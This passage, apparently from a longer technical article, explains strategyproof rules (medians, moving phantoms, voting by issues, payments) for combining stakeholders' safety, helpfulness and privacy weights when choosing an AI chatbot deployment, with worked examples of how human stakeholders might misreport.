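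Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits of device use, with a penalty if a board finds no clinical justification. They cite research in which even a few checks did much to keep people honest, but warn that badly designed audits can backfire. Their account of organ procurement organisations, which offer donated organs to hospitals and may skip the priority list when an organ is at risk of going to waste, illustrates both points. After federal officials began to monitor waste more closely in 2021, the organisations skipped the list much more often, with the rate for kidneys rising from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. Officials began to scrutinise the skipping itself in 2025, and the overall rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. Similarly, stakeholders who know that a developer will check their stated weights against their past approvals may start to choose what they approve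 with the next questionnaire in mind.

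## Aggregation rules that limit the gain from misreporting

Developers can use audits to punish lies only afterwards. They can also remove the incentive to lie by combining the reports with a strategyproof rule, under which no stakeholder can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do.

### The median of one weight

Suppose the developer needs only a safety weight from the stakeholders. The safety team wants 0.5, the regulator 0.3 and the hospital 0.2. If all three report honestly and the developer takes the median, the weight is 0.3. It stays at 0.3 if the team reports 1. The team could change it only by reporting less than 0.3, which would move the weight further from 0.5. The hospital wants a lower weight but could only raise it, and the regulator already has the weight it wants. If the developer averaged the reports instead, the team could raise the weight from 0.33 to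 0.5 by reporting 1.

Taking the median of the reported weights is strategyproof, meaning that no stakeholder can gain by misreporting, if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each stakeholder has an ideal weight and likes a result less the further it is from that ideal on either side. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules which add fixed artificial reports, called phantoms, to the real ones and take the median of them all are also strategyproof. With $n$ stakeholders and $n+1$ phantoms, these are the only strategyproof rules for a single weight that treat stakeholders alike and never jump when a report changes slightly.

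With only two values, such as safety and helpfulness, the median also works for stakeholders who care only about which version the developer deploys. As the safety weight rises, the weighted sum favours safer and less helpful versions. Once the safety weight passes a stakeholder's own, every further switch gives up more helpfulness than that stakeholder thinks the extra safety is worth. The stakeholder's satisfaction with the chosen version therefore also has a single peak.

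### Three medians that sum to 0.8

With three values, the medians of the stakeholders' reports are 0.3 for safety, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for privacy. They sum to 0.8, so they are not a valid set of weights. Dividing each by 0.8 fixes the sum but gives the safety team a reason to misreport again. For example, it could report (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) instead of its true weights, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| | Safety | Helpfulness | Privacy | Total difference from the team's true weights |
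|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, honest reports | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| After dividing by 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Medians after the lie | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| After dividing by 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.17 |

The team cannot raise the safety median, but it can lower the helpfulness median. That reduces the total, and dividing by a smaller total raises the safety weight. The misreport also changes the developer's choice from deployment B to deployment A, because the safety weight is now 1.5 times the helpfulness weight, above the 1.25 times required to choose A.

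### Moving the phantoms

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a way to make the medians sum to one without restoring the incentive to lie. They studied how citizens can divide a public budget among purposes such as health, education and parks. Budget shares, like value weights, are non-negative and sum to one, so the same rules apply to both.

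1. For each value, add $n+1$ phantoms to the $n$ reports, using the same phantoms for every value.
2. Start with all the phantoms at 0, which makes every median 0.
3. Move the phantoms upwards on a fixed schedule. The medians rise with them or stay where they are.
4. Stop when the medians sum to one.

Each schedule gives a different rule. The independent-markets rule places the phantoms for three stakeholders at 0, $t$, $2t$ and $3t$, each capped at 1, and increases $t$ until the medians sum to one. With honest reports, this happens at $t = 1/3$.

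| Value | Reports and phantoms in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1/3, 0.5, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 |
| Helpfulness | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1/3, 0.6, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 |
| Privacy | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 1/3, 0.6, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 |

If the team reports (1, 0, 0), each value still has two reports below one third and one above, so the result is again one third for each value.

Freeman and colleagues show that the rule can also be interpreted as a game. Every stakeholder gets one credit for each value and decides how much of it to spend, and the final weights are proportional to the credits spent. Each stakeholder spends the full credit on each value it considers underweighted and nothing on those it considers overweighted. The game's only equilibrium result is the same as the result of the independent-markets rule. In the example, the safety team spends only on safety, the hospital only on helpfulness and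 the regulator only on privacy. A stakeholder that reports honestly to the independent-markets rule therefore gets as much as it would from its best exaggeration in the game.

One possible concern is that stakeholders could gain by shifting the phantoms. Suppose the team moves all its helpfulness weight to privacy and reports (0.5, 0, 0.5).

1. Keep the phantoms where they were. The privacy median rises from 0.33 to 0.5, further from the team's true weight of 0.2. While the phantoms stay fixed, a lie can only move a median away from the liar's own weight, as in the case of a single weight.
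2. The medians now sum to 1.17, so $t$ has to fall to 0.233. The result becomes (0.30, 0.23, 0.47).

The adjustment in step 2 might help the liar, but it totals 0.17, the same as the harm done in step 1, so it can at most cancel that harm. In this example, the total difference from the team's true weights grows from 0.33 to 0.53. Freeman and colleagues use the same argument, which works for every schedule, to prove that all moving-phantom rules are truthful. They assume that stakeholders judge a result by the total absolute difference between the final weights and their own.

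### Majorities and minorities

The schedule determines how much influence minorities have. If the phantoms move from 0 to 1 one after another, the rule is utilitarian, meaning that it minimises the total difference from everyone's reports. When six stakeholders care only about safety, three only about helpfulness and one only about privacy, the utilitarian rule gives safety all the weight, while the independent-markets rule gives safety 0.6, helpfulness 0.3 and privacy 0.1. Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if, whenever each stakeholder cares about only one value, it weights each value by the share of stakeholders who care about it.

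The utilitarian rule is the only moving-phantom rule whose result can never be changed to help one stakeholder without hurting another. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no truthful rule, moving-phantom or not, can have this property and also be proportional. The paper proposes a moving-phantom rule, UtilProp, that reduces the loss in satisfaction that comes with proportionality. It measures a stakeholder's satisfaction by taking the smaller of the stakeholder's weight and the resulting weight for each value, then adding these up to get the overlap. On every set of reports, UtilProp achieves at least as much total overlap as any other known truthful and proportional rule. With three values, it always reaches at least 73% of the maximum.

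Proportionality is also a weak demand, since few real stakeholders care about only one value. Cembrano and colleagues consider a stronger version in which every stakeholder controls an equal share of the total weight and puts it only on values whose final weight does not exceed what that stakeholder wants. No truthful rule that treats all values alike can guarantee this. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found truthful rules outside the moving-phantom family, but proved that the known worst-case limits on fairness still apply to any truthful rule that treats all stakeholders alike and all values alike and responds continuously to reports.

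### Stakeholders who care about the deployment

By total difference, the report (0.5, 0, 0.5) was a mistake. But the resulting weights give A an overall score of 0.597 and B a score of 0.593, so the developer deploys A instead of B, which it would have deployed after honest reports. If the safety team cares about which chatbot patients will use, it has gained 0.05 points by misreporting, even though the rule is truthful. A and B score the same on privacy, so weight placed there favors neither chatbot, and the team could move weight there from helpfulness. The utilitarian rule is vulnerable to the same misreport.

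Whether stakeholders report truthfully therefore depends on what they want from the weights. If a developer will apply the aggregate weights for years to versions that do not exist yet, a stakeholder may well want them to be as close as possible to its own. But if stakeholders have already seen a menu of two versions, they will probably work out which weights select their favourite. Fixing the scales and collecting the weights before anyone sees the menu helps keep reports truthful.

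When the menu has only two versions, a majority vote is strategyproof for stakeholders who care about the deployment. The safety team and the regulator vote for A, and neither they nor the hospital can gain by voting for the version they like less. However, the result does not reflect how strongly the hospital prefers B.

With three or more versions, strategyproofness can reduce the average reward much more. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ participants, any strategyproof way of training on their comparisons can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof treats training as an election among responses and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if voters can rank the options in any order, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

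Suppose ten stakeholders each care about a different value. Ten specialised versions each score 1 on one of these values and 0 on the others, and an eleventh scores 0.99 on all of them. If the developer follows one stakeholder, the average score is 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the eleventh version. Drawing the stakeholder at random gives the same 0.1, because every stakeholder's favourite is a specialised version. A rule that always chooses between the same two versions cannot choose the eleventh unless the developer happened to include it.

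The bound describes the worst case and assumes that participants can hold any ranking. Stakeholders with only two value weights cannot, so the bound does not apply to the median in that case. More generally, a strategyproof rule can do better than the bound when the developer knows something about what people might want or what the system can do.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an assumption of the latter kind. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows.

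1. Estimate each person's feature weights from that person's labelled comparisons by maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the labels most probable.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set of weights that fit the labels almost as well. The set shrinks as the person labels more comparisons.
3. Take one set of weights from each person's confidence set and compute the median for every feature. Do this for all possible combinations, which gives a set of plausible medians.
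4. Score every policy by its expected reward under the plausible median that is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The medians limit the effect of exaggeration, and the pessimism in step 4 keeps the algorithm from choosing a policy that looks good only because of estimation errors. These errors are also the reason that the method is only approximately strategyproof, since a small error in one person's estimate can change which weight is the median. With $N$ comparisons per person, $d$ features and $k$ people, a person's gain from lying is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than a constant times

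$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The factor $\kappa$ is larger when coverage is worse, meaning that the person's labelled comparisons do less to determine the reward of every policy the system could end up with. If nearly all of someone's comparisons are between equally formal responses, $\kappa$ is large and the guarantee is weak. Ordinary guarantees for learning from feedback require good coverage only of the best policy, but someone who misreports might push the system towards any policy.

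The guarantee also requires that the system can reach every combination of feature levels within their ranges. For example, if the features are formality and length, it must be able to produce short and long responses in both formal and informal styles. The best policy then sets each feature to its highest level if the median weight is positive and to its lowest level if the median weight is negative. With perfect data, this is a majority vote on each feature, so claiming a stronger preference does not change the result.

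For safety, helpfulness and privacy, the requirement would leave no trade-offs to settle. Nobody gives these values a negative weight, so if every combination were possible, everyone would want the version that scores best on all three. Developers ask for value weights because no such version exists. On a menu of A and B, the feature-by-feature median can be manipulated by the false report (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which lowers the helpfulness median and makes A win. The pessimistic median is better suited to features that some people like and others dislike, such as length or formality.

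When people answer honestly, the loss in average reward has an upper bound with two terms. The first shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$ as the number of people, $k$, grows, because the median of their weights is assumed to approach the average. That assumption is reasonable if weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are skewed. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.34, so the rule maximises the feature even though this lowers average reward. The second term grows like $k\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons each person labels. If the number of people doubles, each person has to label about four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant.

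### Voting on each kind of request

A chatbot answers many kinds of request, and people can disagree about each kind separately. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use this to find strategyproof rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume the developer already has everyone's reported feature weights and every request offers the system two possible answers. For each request, they subtract the second answer's features from the first's and multiply the result by the probability of giving the first answer minus one half. The average over all requests is the system's impact. A person's benefit from the system, compared with tossing a coin for each request, is the sum of the impact on each feature multiplied by that person's weight for it.

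According to the paper, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it in effect gives each participant a menu of possible impacts that depends only on the other participants' reports, and picks that participant's favourite from it. In the majority vote between A and B, the hospital and the regulator vote for different versions, so the safety team's menu contains both. If they had agreed, it would have contained only one. Nobody has managed to list all the rules of this form.

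Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a large family of aggregation rules that limit the gain from misreporting, called voting by issues. For each request, every participant casts one vote for the answer their weights favour, and an additional vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to give it. Suppose a cautious answer to one kind of request adds 0.4 to safety and subtracts 0.5 from helpfulness, and for another kind, reading the patient's record adds 0.3 to safety and subtracts 0.4 from privacy.

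| Stakeholder | Cautious answer? | Read the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital | No | No |
| Regulator | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | No |

If the safety team reports (1, 0, 0), its votes stay the same, so it gains nothing. With averaged weights, the same report would change both decisions in its favour.

Another member of this family is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws a participant with fixed probabilities and follows that participant's wishes. Drawing one participant for the whole deployment has the same expected impact as drawing a new one for every request. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single trained model can reproduce this impact to any desired accuracy, without storing a separate model for each person. In the table's example, if each participant were equally likely to be drawn, the model would give the cautious answer two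 thirds of the time and read the record one third of the time.

In some settings, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that also follows participants whenever they all agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite two classical results that show this. One allows participants to have any preferences over the outcomes. In the other, each participant has an ideal point in a continuous range of outcomes and always prefers a blend of two equally good outcomes to either of them. When benefits are weighted sums, participants are indifferent between the blend and the two outcomes, and this narrower class of preferences allows other strategyproof rules, such as a majority vote on every request.

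There is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can perform in the worst case. Suppose two people disagree strongly about one feature and both mildly like another, and the system can only provide more of one by giving up some of the other. Each person's ideal system gives up most of the feature they both like to satisfy that person on the disputed one. Picking one of these two systems at random cancels out the disputed feature on average and provides almost none of the feature they both like.

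Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in real data. They applied random dictatorship to choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, with the chatbot data coming from 2,387 people. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit, and it lost least where majorities were large. It still left some of the people who had rated chatbot responses worse off than a coin toss would have, but so did the system with the highest total benefit.

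The paper also shows when ordinary pooled feedback is strategyproof. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, training on pooled labels has the same effect as a voting-by-issues rule, provided that the training requests match those the system receives in use and the system reproduces the frequencies in the labels. The earlier example of manipulation under Borda count falls outside these conditions because the developer deployed only the top-ranked response. If people choose with the usual random errors, pooled feedback is no longer strategyproof. A participant then gains by answering more consistently than their true preferences would lead them to, and the gain grows with consistency.

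The framework adds up benefits over separate requests, so it leaves out preferences about the overall pattern across requests, such as the regulator wanting refusals to fall equally on all groups of patients.

### Charging for influence

Economists often use payments to encourage honest reporting. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, the developer chooses the version with the highest total reported score, and each stakeholder pays for the loss its report causes the others. Suppose one point of overall score is worth $1 million to each stakeholder. With honest reports, B wins by 1.90 points to 1.80. Without the hospital, A would have won by 0.12 points, so the hospital pays $120,000 for a change worth $220,000 to it. The other two pay nothing, because B would still have won if either one had been left out.

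If the safety team reports (1, 0, 0), A wins. But the hospital and the regulator together lose 0.15 points, so the team must pay $150,000 for an improvement that is worth $50,000 to it. Unlike the median and the vote, this scheme also selects the deployment with the highest total score when everyone reports honestly.

The payment scheme does not stop stakeholders from lying together. If the safety team and the regulator both report (0.75, 0, 0.25), A wins and neither pays, since A would have won even if either one had stayed away. The scheme also needs a common exchange rate between scores and money, and it favours stakeholders that can afford to pay. A regulator seems unlikely to pay a developer to make a chatbot safer. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several proposals to use payments in training on human feedback, but they avoid using them because payments are often impractical.

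Credits could replace money when the same parties meet repeatedly. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest a credit system to discourage hospitals from turning down usable organs, and point to similar schemes meant to make hospitals report their patients and donors honestly in kidney exchanges. A developer that consults the same stakeholders on every release could give each a fixed budget of credits, so that using many on one decision leaves a stakeholder with less influence on the next. This scheme would need its own proof of truthfulness, because the value of a saved credit depends on which decisions the stakeholders expect later.

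### Running a rule as a questionnaire

Most of these rules start from a complete report, but a developer usually has to build that report from a stakeholder's answers. Freeman and colleagues' theorem covers only complete reports, though a short argument extends it to the case where every stakeholder privately answers the 16-question binary search and the developer applies the independent-markets rule to the estimates.

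1. Whatever answers a stakeholder gives, the search returns some set of weights. Lying in the questionnaire is therefore the same as submitting a false report.
2. Honest answers lead to an estimate whose total difference from the true weights is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. If the estimate were exactly right, no false report could do better than the honest one. Because it can be off by $\varepsilon$, a lie can bring the result closer to the stakeholder's true weights by at most $2\varepsilon$.

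For the 16-question search, $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.016, so nobody can gain more than about 0.03 in total difference. One more question per ratio roughly halves this limit. The limit relies on honest stakeholders making no mistakes, and it still applies only to stakeholders who judge the result by total difference.

With three stakeholders, this takes 48 questions. The developer can often ask fewer by using one stakeholder's answers to decide what to ask another. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend this approach for organ allocation, arguing that finding the best policy usually requires knowing only some aspects of each party's preferences. They do not say how many questions it would take.

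In the three-stakeholder example, nine questions are enough. The developer asks each stakeholder whether each of its weights is above one third. For safety, the developer offers a choice between two thirds of a full safety gain and one third of a full gain in both helpfulness and privacy. The answers show that exactly one stakeholder is above one third on each value, so all three medians are one third when $t = 1/3$. These medians sum to one, so the developer has the exact result without knowing anyone's exact weights. With less convenient weights, the developer would have to try other values of $t$ and ask more questions.

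| Rule | Questions in the example |
|---|---|
| Majority vote between A and B | 3 |
| Random dictatorship with a menu of three versions | 6 |
| Independent markets, asking only what the result depends on | 9 |
| Independent markets, after a full search for everyone's weights | 48 |

In the nine-question version, honest reporting is still a stakeholder's best strategy if the others' answers follow from some fixed weights, whether true or false. But it may not be best if stakeholders can see each other's answers, because they can then react to them. Suppose the developer takes the median safety weight in an open meeting. The regulator says it will claim a weight of 0 if the safety team claims more than 0.4, and 0.4 otherwise. If the team honestly reports 0.5, the median is the hospital's 0.2. If it reports 0.39, the median is 0.39, which the team prefers. The developer can prevent such threats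 by keeping the answers private until everyone has finished.

Questions can also reveal other people's answers. For example, in the search for an acceptable mixture, the proposal of 70% strict traffic revealed the hospital's limit, which the safety team needs to know to exaggerate safely. Such knowledge doesn't help a liar under a strategyproof rule, but it makes lying safer under most other rules. A developer that uses an adaptive method with a manipulable rule should therefore mix in questions that do not depend on anyone else's answers.

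The pessimistic median needs more caution because its guarantee assumes that the developer chose everyone's comparisons in advance, so that a person can influence the labels but not the coverage $\kappa$. In an adaptive questionnaire, earlier answers determine which comparisons come next, so a person could steer the questions away from a feature and leave its weight uncertain. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof does not bound the gain from doing this.

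Stakeholders also have to believe that honesty is in their interest. Anagnostides and colleagues report the objection that people who do not understand a rule may distrust it and try to game it anyway. They answer that hospitals accepted kidney-exchange algorithms after extensive testing, even though clinicians cannot follow them in detail. Stakeholders can understand a majority vote without such testing. For the independent-markets rule, a developer could let stakeholders enter false reports in a simulator and see how the final weights change. But if the simulator also displayed the winning deployment, the safety team could use it to learn how to get A.
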